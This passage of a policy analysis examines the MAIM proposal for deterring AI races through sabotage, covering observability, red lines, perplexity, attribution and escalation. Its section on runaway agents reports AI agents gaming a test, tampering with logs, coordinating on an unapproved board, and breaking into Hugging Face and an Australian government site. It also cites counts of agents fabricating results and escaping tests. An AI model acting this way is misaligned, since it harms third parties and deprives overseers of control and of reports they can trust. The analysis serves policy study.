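Strikes would also reduce the value of the time they gained. A country that had lost its data centers would probably move its remaining AI work into protected sites under military or intelligence control. Its researchers would face pressure to develop whatever could defeat the attacker, and would have less time to make their systems safe. If the country later won the race, it would have good reason to treat the attacker as an enemy.

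### Is stopping as costly as being sabotaged?

Even if sabotage worked every time, the threat of it might not persuade a state to halt its AI program. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state that halts its program ends up essentially as badly off as one whose program is sabotaged, because both lose the program. A threatened state may as well continue and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

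This can be put as a simple bet. Let G be the value of completing the project, C the cost of attempting it, s the chance that sabotage destroys it, and K any further harm from the attack. If halting is worth zero, the state should continue when

(1 − s)G − sK − C > 0.

Suppose G is 100 and C is 5. If sabotage ends the project but does no other harm, K is zero and the state should continue unless sabotage has at least a 95% chance of success. If sabotage also causes losses of 50, the threshold falls to about 63%. But the strike model suggests sabotage would only delay the project. If the state still expected to gain half the original value after the delay, the threshold would rise back to 95%, even with the losses of 50.

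A state loses less by halting than by being attacked if halting lets it keep its data centers for other uses. Rehman and colleagues' objection is therefore strongest against limited sabotage, which ruins one training run but leaves the hardware intact. It is weaker against missile strikes, which also destroy the hardware, but governments will be much more reluctant to order those. The calculation also assumes that halting leaves a state no worse off. If its rival kept going, halting could leave it much worse off, and the threat of sabotage would deter it even less.

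Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a state from pursuing superintelligence. They want rivals to threaten sabotage over especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion. A state could then avoid attack by giving up that method, a much smaller sacrifice than halting its whole AI program. This answers the objection well, provided the remaining methods are attractive enough and rivals can tell which methods the state is using.

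They also argue that a state that insisted on continuing would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. In their view, ignoring milder sabotage and refusing to negotiate would also reveal the state's hostile intentions and justify stronger measures. This part of their reply is less reassuring, because they concede that milder sabotage may fail and rely on the threat of something worse. A state might also protect its project and refuse inspections because it feared attack, without seeking dominance.

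Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. That is plausible for a government that doubts how much it would gain from superintelligence, but less so for one that thinks losing the race would mean permanent subjection.

### Cyber sabotage as a cheaper option

A government would probably try cyberattacks long before missiles, because cyberattacks could interfere with an AI project without killing anyone and the government could hope to keep its role secret. The strike model does not estimate how much cyberattacks would delay a project.

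Sabotage might not buy a lasting delay, partly because that would require many attacks, and successful cyberattacks are hard to repeat. Once defenders discover how an attacker got in, they can fix the weakness. After a few serious incidents, AI companies might also isolate their most important systems and screen their employees more carefully, which could make further attacks harder.

Advances in AI are making the attacks easier to carry out. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help, although the designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, only eight months earlier, AISI had reported the first model to complete its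 simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50 in computing. But the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. An AI company that expected foreign sabotage would be a harder target. AISI also tested only whether a model could break into a network, which is far less than setting back a national AI program by a year.

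Tests on real software and hardware show a similar trend but are less conclusive. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, and attacking a well-protected AI project might well be as difficult as those.

Cheap attack tools also spread quickly. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models in cyber ability by four to seven months, according to AISI figures in The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI cautions that open models may not match the most recent advances as quickly. If they do, states without a strong AI industry, such as Russia, could attempt sabotage, as could groups outside government control.

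Defenders can use AI too. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing weaknesses at record rates in September 2026. He also quoted a British cybersecurity official who thinks attackers will benefit more because they can use AI more freely. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that AI-assisted attacks had increased since September and become cheaper to carry out. The attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses, so organizations with good basic security had a much better chance of avoiding them.

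AI's ability to find new weaknesses with little effort may be the most important change for a state considering sabotage. An attacker that can soon find another weakness loses less when a defender fixes one. Repeated cyberattacks would then be a more practical way to slow a rival, and a government could begin them years before it had the evidence to justify a missile strike. It would also be more tempted to act on a weak suspicion, since a mistaken attack would seem to have only minor consequences. The rival might judge those consequences very differently, especially if it discovered several intrusions at once and could not tell whether they were meant to slow an AI project or prepare for war.

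## Can rivals tell how close a project is and agree on what would justify sabotage?

A government considering sabotage has to judge how close a foreign AI project is to a decisive lead, usually without seeing inside it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) calls this limited visibility a critical vulnerability of MAIM. Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks the United States and China are both likely to misjudge each other's progress, and that a misjudgment could start the conflict that deterrence is meant to prevent.

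### What outsiders can see

Chips, data centers and power plants are hard to hide. MAIM's proponents rely heavily on them, and Arnold agrees that governments should track them. But hardware only indicates how much computation a country could carry out. An observer also needs to know what the computation is for and how well the software uses it. Much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning more from the same data, and satellites cannot photograph any of these.

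Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publicly released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less money and infrastructure than American companies were using for their best models, and credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. If DeepSeek had kept the model to itself, foreign governments would have had even less information.

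The number of developers makes rivals' progress harder to track. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and Remler's CNAS report *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Many of the labs work at several sites. A breakthrough at any of them could come quickly, leaving rivals little time to notice and interpret it.

China can probably judge American progress more easily than the US can judge China's. Security at American labs is weak, and spying is easier in an open society than in China, where leading AI firms have close ties to the state. Chinese firms do release many of their models with open weights, so American analysts can download and test them. Remler found that by June 2026 the US Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late. The technical work was already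 finished, so the delay is weak evidence of what American intelligence agencies knew. But Remler also recommended that the government set up a classified program to test Chinese models, which suggests that secret testing was limited too.

A rival may also have good information about a project and still misjudge its consequences. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects Chinese spies to follow American AI development closely, but notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the skeptics are wrong, an American project could still catch China by surprise. Delaney estimates a roughly 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence.

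Better spying would help rivals tell how close a lab is to superintelligence, but the same information can help them get there first, so the lab has good reason to treat any spy as a thief. Arnold expects governments to respond with more secrecy and perhaps with false information that makes their projects look less advanced. Delaney mentions that labs could keep their projects visible by stopping short of the strictest level of cybersecurity. That would also make theft easier, which a government that thinks it is ahead is unlikely to accept.

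### How often would an alarm be right?

Arnold describes two kinds of error. In a false positive, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips, wrongly concludes that it is racing ahead, and sabotages what is really a harmless plan for a nationwide cloud computing service. In a false negative, American agencies fail to notice that China has started using a powerful new model design, and they do nothing until China has superintelligence.

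False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones, because most large AI projects are probably not bids for dominance. For example, if 50 of 1,000 suspect projects were real bids, and intelligence agencies flagged 80% of those and 10% of the 950 harmless projects, they would raise 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of the alarms would be correct.

In general, if b is the share of suspect projects that are real bids, h the share of real bids that the agencies flag, and f the share of harmless projects that they flag, the chance that an alarm is right is

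bh / (bh + (1 − b)f).

| Real bids among suspects (b) | Real bids flagged (h) | Harmless projects flagged (f) | Chance that an alarm is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 80% | 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 40% | 1% | 68% |
| 1% | 80% | 10% | 7% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% makes alarms much more reliable, as the second row shows. But agencies usually reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence, which also makes them miss more real bids. In the third row, about two-thirds of alarms are correct, but the agencies miss 30 of the 50 real bids.

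A second source can help if it is independent of the first. If two independent sources each perform as in the first row and both raise an alarm, the chance that they are right is about 77%. Two analysts worried about the same new data center are not independent sources.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what each error would cost. Let M be the harm that sabotage would prevent if the project were a real bid, and F the harm from sabotaging a harmless project, including the risk of war. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, sabotage is better than waiting when

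pM > (1 − p)F, or p > F / (F + M).

If M is three times F, the government should act once p exceeds 25%. It would then act on the 30% alarm, even though seven in ten such attacks would hit harmless projects. If M and F are equal, it should wait until p exceeds 50%. Since sabotage may only delay a project, M should include only the harm that a delay would prevent. A frightened government might instead count everything it could lose to a superintelligent rival, and so attack on much weaker evidence.

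Arnold adds that each side may worry about the other's false alarms. Leaders who think their rival is about to sabotage them over a false alarm have a reason to strike first, and the rival knows this. A government could therefore be in danger even if it did not plan to seek dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of such misjudgments on the race itself. But a policy of sabotaging threatening projects makes it more likely that a government will act on its mistakes. MAIM would have to improve governments' information enough to offset this, perhaps through the inspections its proponents recommend.

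### Possible red lines

Governments would make fewer mistakes if they agreed on which activities would justify sabotage. Developers would know what to avoid, and intelligence agencies would know what to look for.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an intelligence recursion as a red line, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that a large one in a rival state would clearly warrant sabotage. But Delaney points out that automation increases gradually, with no obvious point at which AI-assisted research becomes a recursion. A company could keep a few people to approve decisions that AI systems had effectively already made. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a data center was running AI researchers or answering customers' questions.

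David Abecassis, another critic of MAIM, objects that a recursion could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before rivals had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years. They add that if a recursion came too late to serve as a warning, the same inspections and monitoring could help states enforce an earlier red line.

This reply is reasonable if the projections are right, but rivals can respond only after they detect the recursion. If the recursion took six months and a rival needed four to be confident it had started, the rival would have two months left to negotiate or act. An earlier red line would leave more time, but it would prohibit more research that is useful and probably harmless, so states would be less willing to accept it.

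An agreed limit on compute, such as a cap on the computation used to train a single model, would be easier to observe because outsiders can estimate roughly how many chips a country has. A number is also easier to negotiate over than a phrase like "fully autonomous". But Delaney warns that a state could add computing capacity and lengthen its training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a confrontation.

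A fixed compute limit would also become less useful as software improved. If the computation needed to achieve the same result halved each year, after three years a developer would need only 12.5 units of compute for what once took 100. States would have to halve the limit every year to keep it equally strict. DeepSeek's success with R1 suggests that a country with fewer chips has a particular incentive to find such savings.

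States could instead base a red line on what a model can do, such as whether it can carry out AI research without help. Better algorithms would not get around this red line, because it would not depend on how much hardware the developer had used. But a foreign government can test a model only if it has access to it, and a state seeking a decisive lead would probably keep its best models secret. Testing also happens after at least some training is complete, when the dangerous ability may already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a red line because the term is too vague for a rival to know what to expect.

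### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure of progress that AI developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use it to compare their models, and publishes the company's own record.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. It describes the model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to teach the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant.

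To calculate perplexity, developers take the probability p that the model gave to each word that actually came next. The average of −ln p is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one-quarter would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, while a probability of one-half would give a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

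OpenAI's published losses are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses of roughly 0.68 to 0.70.

Pretraining loss has also started to fall much faster, according to an analysis by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. It reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, after the trend changed in February 2026.

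Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one. A foreign government that had relied on the older trend could therefore have badly overestimated how much time it had. The newer trend is less certain because it covers less than a year. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. He doubts this, but OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of test text is small.

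OpenAI wants developers to use such measurements to set limits on themselves. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published at the end of November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability. Under this plan, companies would slow down for safety, without any sabotage. But if companies adopted a limit, governments could also treat it as a red line.

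Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December by publishing his own company's loss curve and explaining why loss would make a poor limit. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not reflect reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss, although o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly observes in his post that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly.

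A limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Lorica reports that Anthropic also worries that developers would spend the waiting period finding better ways to train models, and might then advance very quickly once the limit was raised.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that the capabilities of open-weight models with the same perplexity have risen 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this also held for the leading companies' closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, especially once a cap pushed developers toward other methods. Even so, a state could stay within a perplexity red line for years while its models became much more capable.

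### Could a rival observe perplexity?

Anyone can measure the perplexity of a model whose pretrained version is available to download, so American analysts could do this for many Chinese models. For a closed model, a foreign government would have to trust the developer's figures, steal the model or persuade the developer to let inspectors in.

The published figures are also hard to compare. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. A common set of test documents would solve part of this problem, but the documents would have to stay secret from every developer, because a model trained on them would predict them unusually well. Rival states would also need to agree on who chooses the documents and who runs the test.

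Kaplan says AI labs already rarely share this information, and Pachocki acknowledges that publishing it gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. If a low enough number could lead to sabotage, developers would have a much stronger reason to withhold it or to choose test documents that made their models look weaker. A rival might then be alarmed when a company stopped publishing, even if the company only wanted to protect its trade secrets.

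Perplexity could still help rivals that already wanted to reassure each other. A steady, verified record of it would be evidence against a sudden breakthrough in pretraining, and a sharp fall would be a reason to ask questions. But rivals would need to combine it with other evidence. Lorica suggests paying at least as much attention to the share of model development done by AI, which is closer to what the proposed red line on recursion covers. Developers can measure this share better than anyone else, but a developer planning a recursion would have a strong incentive to understate it.

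### The case for leaving red lines vague

Hendrycks and Khoja do not think MAIM needs a precise red line. They point out that American generals have said a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The generals did not specify the threshold, and no rival has seemed interested in testing it. Hendrycks and Khoja also note that laws often use deliberately loose terms such as "reasonable" and still influence behavior.

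Vagueness has an advantage, since a state that knows exactly where the line is can safely go right up to it. Delaney gives the example of NATO countries, which have not specified exactly what a Russian jet or drone near their territory would have to do before they shot it down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew they would never shoot. Uncertainty about China's limits might similarly discourage the United States from racing as fast as it could, and would make it harder to evade a compute limit by expanding in small steps.

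These comparisons are less helpful when the forbidden activity resembles ordinary business. A government knows when it is attacking a power grid or sending a jet across a border, but an AI company automating more of its research may not realize it has done something a foreign government considers intolerable. Vague laws also work partly because courts settle what they mean, and rival states have no court that both would obey.

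A vague red line would also cause more false alarms if it led intelligence agencies to treat more projects as suspect. Suppose 5% of the projects they investigated were real bids, and investigating a larger group lowered that share to 1%. The chance that an alarm was right would fall from 30% to 7%, even if the intelligence were just as good.

Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to reduce the uncertainty by talking regularly about how they would respond to particular developments. The red lines would start out ambiguous and become clearer over time. This is more promising than keeping them vague indefinitely, but a government would have to reveal some of what it fears, and its rival would have to believe it. Delaney observes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so Washington might dismiss another one as a bluff.

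Hendrycks and Khoja say that if talking failed, the other side would learn from the first mild acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line. Delaney also thinks rivals could communicate limits by escalating gradually, which would leave time to negotiate. But this works only if the victim realizes that the damage was deliberate and works out which of its activities provoked it. The more carefully the attacker hides its role, the less likely the victim is to do either.

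## Could an accident or a runaway AI agent be mistaken for sabotage?

A government whose AI project suffers a serious failure has to work out whether anyone caused it and, if so, who. It might take an accident for an attack. It might blame the wrong state for a real attack. Or it might treat something that an AI agent did on its own as the policy of the country the agent came from. (An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer or using websites.)

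### Accidents that look like attacks

Large training runs often break down. When Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, roughly once every three hours, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Meta attributed most of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Software bugs, bad data and power problems can also stop a run.

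Sabotage could go unnoticed among these failures. If they happen at random and average 419 in 54 days, the count will normally vary by about 20 in either direction (the square root of 419), so 20 extra failures would not stand out. They would also do little harm, making interruptions only about 5% more common. Sabotage that delayed a project by several months would be harder to pass off as routine. But a rare accident can also cause months of delay, and investigators would have few earlier cases to compare it with.

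Investigators' conclusions also depend on what they expected. Suppose they find evidence four times as likely to turn up after sabotage as after an accident. If they initially thought 5% of such failures were sabotage, the evidence raises the probability to about 17%. If a rival had threatened to sabotage the project and they started at 25%, the same evidence raises it to about 57%. A doctrine of mutual sabotage therefore makes ordinary accidents more dangerous, even if nobody carries out a threat.

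Failures are especially suspicious when several happen close together, for example if a cloud provider, a large bank, a phone company, an intelligence agency and the air traffic control system all had serious outages in the same week.

Chance alone can produce a week like that. If failures this serious happen independently and average one a week, any given week has about a 0.4% chance of five or more, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. Failures can also share an innocent cause, such as a faulty software update that many organizations install at once. In calm times, officials could investigate before drawing conclusions, but during a standoff over an American AI project, they might well take the outage at the intelligence agency for the start of a larger attack.

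### Finding out who did it

Sometimes a victim knows it was attacked but cannot tell by whom. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes a break-in at the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face used its own AI to detect and analyze the attack, and could tell that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole operation.

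The company did not know whose agents they were. According to SecurityBrief UK, it could not say which model had powered them, or whether the attacker had bypassed the safeguards on a commercial model or used an open-weight model that had none. It called in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

If the model had open weights, identifying it would not have identified the attacker. Finding that an attack on an American lab used a Chinese model would be weak evidence of a Chinese operation. Wildeford expects attribution to become even harder, since advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style, communication patterns and ways of operating.

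The risk of blaming the wrong country matters most when a third country would gain from a clash between the two leading AI powers. Russia, for example, could sabotage an American project and leave signs pointing to China. Washington would probably already suspect Beijing, because China has the most obvious reason to stop an American lead, so the planted evidence would only have to confirm that suspicion.

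Investigators can usually gather better evidence if they have more time. But a government that thinks its rival is months from a decisive advantage may feel it cannot spend those months investigating.

Hugging Face learned within days what was behind the attack. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model were responsible, according to Secure Blink's *Hugging Face did not know at the time of its own disclosure*.

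### Agents acting without orders

OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, later sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days to reconstruct what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved.

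About 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the board to help one another cheat, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs along the way. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which was an offshoot of this effort.

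OpenAI did not notice for a week, according to unnamed sources in a report listed in iTnews' *Weekly Security Wrap* (2026). Hugging Face had contained the threat long before then.

If the target had been a leading Chinese AI lab, Chinese investigators would have seen hundreds of coordinated attackers using tools from America's best-known AI company to go after a competitor's files. They would have had no obvious way to discover that the attackers were trying to get a better test score. If Beijing had called Washington that week, American officials would have honestly but wrongly denied any involvement, because OpenAI itself did not yet know, and the denial would have looked like a lie when the truth came out.

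Something similar happened to a government, although a friendly one. In September 2026, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), an Associated Press story, dates the intrusion to July 18, while Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) puts it in June. Australian agencies did not detect it and learned of it only on September 10, at least 54 days after the intrusion, when OpenAI emailed a department's generic address.

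On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face break-in. The agency did not know that an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian government system by then, whichever date for that intrusion is correct.

The damage was small. The agent reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records. Albanese said three other government websites might be affected but did not confirm that the agent had entered them. OpenAI said its models were trying to look up answers and took actions the company did not intend.

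Even with OpenAI's help, the government was slow to understand the intrusion. Its services minister said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until a technical briefing on September 22, twelve days after the email. Albanese said he assumed there were commercial reasons for the agent's interest in spending on medicines. People naturally look for a human purpose behind an intrusion, and a suspicious rival would look for a hostile one.

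Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, and the government's inquiry will examine whether the company could face criminal charges. His deputy, Richard Marles, stressed that nobody had asked the agent to carry out the intrusion. Australia therefore treated it as a company's failure, which was easy to do with a company from an allied country. The United States might not extend the same trust to a Chinese lab with close ties to the state.

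Cory Alpert argues in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the Australian case was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without a political decision. The break-in at Hugging Face had raised it two months earlier, but Alpert is right that an attack on a government is more dangerous than one on a company. News of the Australian breach broke during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, when the two governments most likely to misread such an act were meeting.

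Like OpenAI, Anthropic has disclosed that its software unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during internal tests, according to *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026).

METR has counted 44 cases at the leading AI companies of agents defying their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. As such acts become more common, a victim of apparent sabotage has more reason to consider that nobody ordered it. They also give real saboteurs an excuse, because a government that deliberately attacked a rival's lab could plausibly blame a badly supervised test.

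An admission like OpenAI's therefore needs evidence behind it. OpenAI published a 37-page account of the Hugging Face attack and let the outside investigators publish 91 pages of their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Most victims of hacking get much less. But the investigators were Americans working in OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI decided which dates they could examine. Beijing would have wanted to see more. A US–China channel for AI incidents could carry an admission quickly, but only if the developer had noticed the incident.

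### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military with the false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN first reported the incident on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The incident is the closest that AI is publicly known to have come to causing a military clash between the United States and China that year, and it involved neither sabotage nor a runaway agent.

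Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives a full account of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the result as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

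The military began planning to intercept the ship, but the operation did not go ahead. Shortly before it was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that the analyst had used AI to help produce it, and found the error.

Some of this account is better supported than the rest. The CNN extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) attributes the plan to intercept the ship to four unnamed sources. Two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said that military planes were in the air. Only one said that the report "almost started a war". According to Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026), a Defense Department official declined to discuss specific intelligence reports or "alleged operational planning".

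Biddle, writing in The Intercept, goes much further, relying on CNN's account to present the episode as one that could have led to human extinction. The evidence supports the claim that an armed boarding nearly happened. For extinction to follow, China would have had to answer the boarding with force, and the fighting would then have had to grow into a nuclear war. Both steps were possible, but nothing in CNN's reporting shows how likely they were. Biddle's point that the AI was under direct human supervision throughout is better supported. An analyst asked the question and circulated the answer, and other people nearly acted on it.

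That makes the episode more relevant to sabotage, because governments would use much the same process to judge a rival's AI project or trace a cyberattack. The ship report would have seemed to draw on both public and secret evidence, but a single mistaken interpretation linked the two. Its official format would have made it look more reliable than it was. *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (Geo News, 2026) reports that sources told CNN similar errors had occurred elsewhere in American intelligence, and that pressure to work faster could make analysts check AI output less carefully.

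Officials caught this error by asking where the report had come from, and any government could make that question a routine step before using force. A claim about a ship's cargo is fairly easy to check, though. In the hours before an attack, it would be much harder to disprove a claim about why a foreign lab is running a particular computation or who ordered an intrusion.

### Does deterrence need a culprit?

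Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence by denial works even if nobody can identify the saboteur. Their argument is good for the decision to start a project, but accidents and stray attacks weaken it, because sabotage deters a state from crossing a red line only if staying behind the line is safer.

Suppose rivals wreck 60% of the projects that cross the line and none of the others. Crossing then adds 60 percentage points to the risk of losing the project. If accidents, runaway agents and third parties also ruin 30% of all projects, the chance of loss is 72% for a project that crosses the line and 30% for one that doesn't. Crossing now adds only 42 points, so restraint protects a project less.

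After a project fails, the victim has to decide whether to retaliate and against whom, and each possible mistake makes that decision less certain. Suppose officials are 90% sure that the failure was an attack. If it was, they are 80% sure it came from China, and if it came from China, they are 80% sure that the government ordered it. The chance that the Chinese government ordered an attack is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 58%. At those odds, retaliation makes sense only if the harm of punishing an innocent government is less than about 1.4 times the benefit of punishing a guilty one. Between nuclear powers, the harm could be far greater than that, so the victim should usually hold back.

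Doubt about who is responsible for an attack can keep the peace, because leaders without proof can justify restraint to their own public. But an attacker can count on that restraint and keep going, and after several unexplained failures the victim's leaders may stop requiring proof before they retaliate.

The problem is worst in cyberspace, where a campaign of sabotage would probably begin, because intrusions are usually harder to trace than missiles. The harsher responses in MAIM's proposed series are punishments, so a government must identify a culprit before using them. It might have to do so before it understands the intrusion.

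## How could sabotage of AI infrastructure lead to conventional or nuclear war?

A single act of sabotage against an AI project would be unlikely to start a war by itself. The target government would have to respond with something worse, and the other government would have to retaliate. Such escalation can be deliberate, inadvertent or accidental. A government escalates deliberately when it knowingly crosses a threshold, for example by bombing a data center after a cyberattack has failed. It escalates inadvertently when it acts without realizing that its rival will see the action as crossing a threshold. Escalation is accidental when nobody in charge chose the result, for example when malicious code spreads beyond its target or a missile hits the wrong building.

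Threats can discourage deliberate escalation, but they do little to prevent accidents. They may also make inadvertent escalation more likely, because frightened governments assume the worst about each other's moves. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat.

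War would require several bad decisions in a row, so any one act of sabotage is less likely to cause it. Suppose the victim of a covert attack discovers it and blames the right country half the time, retaliates openly in 30% of those cases, and provokes a military response in 30% of those. Each covert attack would then have a 4.5% chance of leading to open fighting. If one in ten of those conflicts became nuclear, the chance of nuclear war would be 0.45% per attack.

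But a lasting delay would probably require repeated attacks. Ten independent attacks with these odds would have a 37% chance of leading to open fighting and a 4% chance of leading to nuclear war. The odds are invented, and in a real campaign they would probably worsen as the victim lost patience. Halving the chance of any one step halves the risk from each attack, so governments can reduce the risk without making every step less likely.

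### Retaliation that grows

Suppose China disrupts an American training run and the United States disrupts a Chinese one in return. Each side knows its own losses in detail but has to guess at the other's. If each tries to inflict exactly the damage it suffered, but judges its own losses to be 50% greater than the attacker does, every reply will be 50% larger than the attack before it. The sixth reply will be more than eleven times the size of the original attack, and both governments may sincerely believe they have acted proportionately throughout.

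An exchange of sabotage becomes much more dangerous when one side runs out of AI targets it can reach covertly and has to decide whether to stop or attack something else, such as a power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja note that American generals have raised the possibility of a nuclear response to attacks on critical infrastructure.

Either government could interrupt this exchange by not retaliating for the latest attack. That is easier while the attacks are secret, because leaders don't have to explain their restraint to an angry public. They could also respond without sabotage, such as by privately presenting their evidence and threatening sanctions, which would avoid a contest over whose sabotage did more damage.

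### When covert sabotage fails

A failed covert operation may leave the attacker worse off than doing nothing would have. The victim learns how worried its rival is, repairs the weakness and probably works faster. The attacker's leaders then have less time to choose between accepting the other side's progress, negotiating and using open force. Officials who justified the operation by calling the rival's AI project an intolerable threat will find it awkward to say afterwards that their country can live with it.

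Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, expects covert sabotage to fail more often over time, as AI companies defend themselves better and AI systems do more of the work and check it for errors. If he is right, governments will have to decide sooner than MAIM's proponents hope whether to use open force.

Rehman and colleagues identified another source of pressure. As Mazarr restates it, a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival attacks can prevent the attack. A rival that believed this would see a failed operation as a reason to hurry.

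Leaders could reduce this pressure by approving covert sabotage only if they were prepared to accept its failure. Using force would then require a separate decision, based on fresh intelligence and preferably made with advisers who had not planned the sabotage. The victim could also interrupt the escalation by offering to slow its AI project. The sabotage attempt would give it good evidence that its rival feared the project, but anger at home would make the offer hard to defend politically.

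### Strikes on home territory

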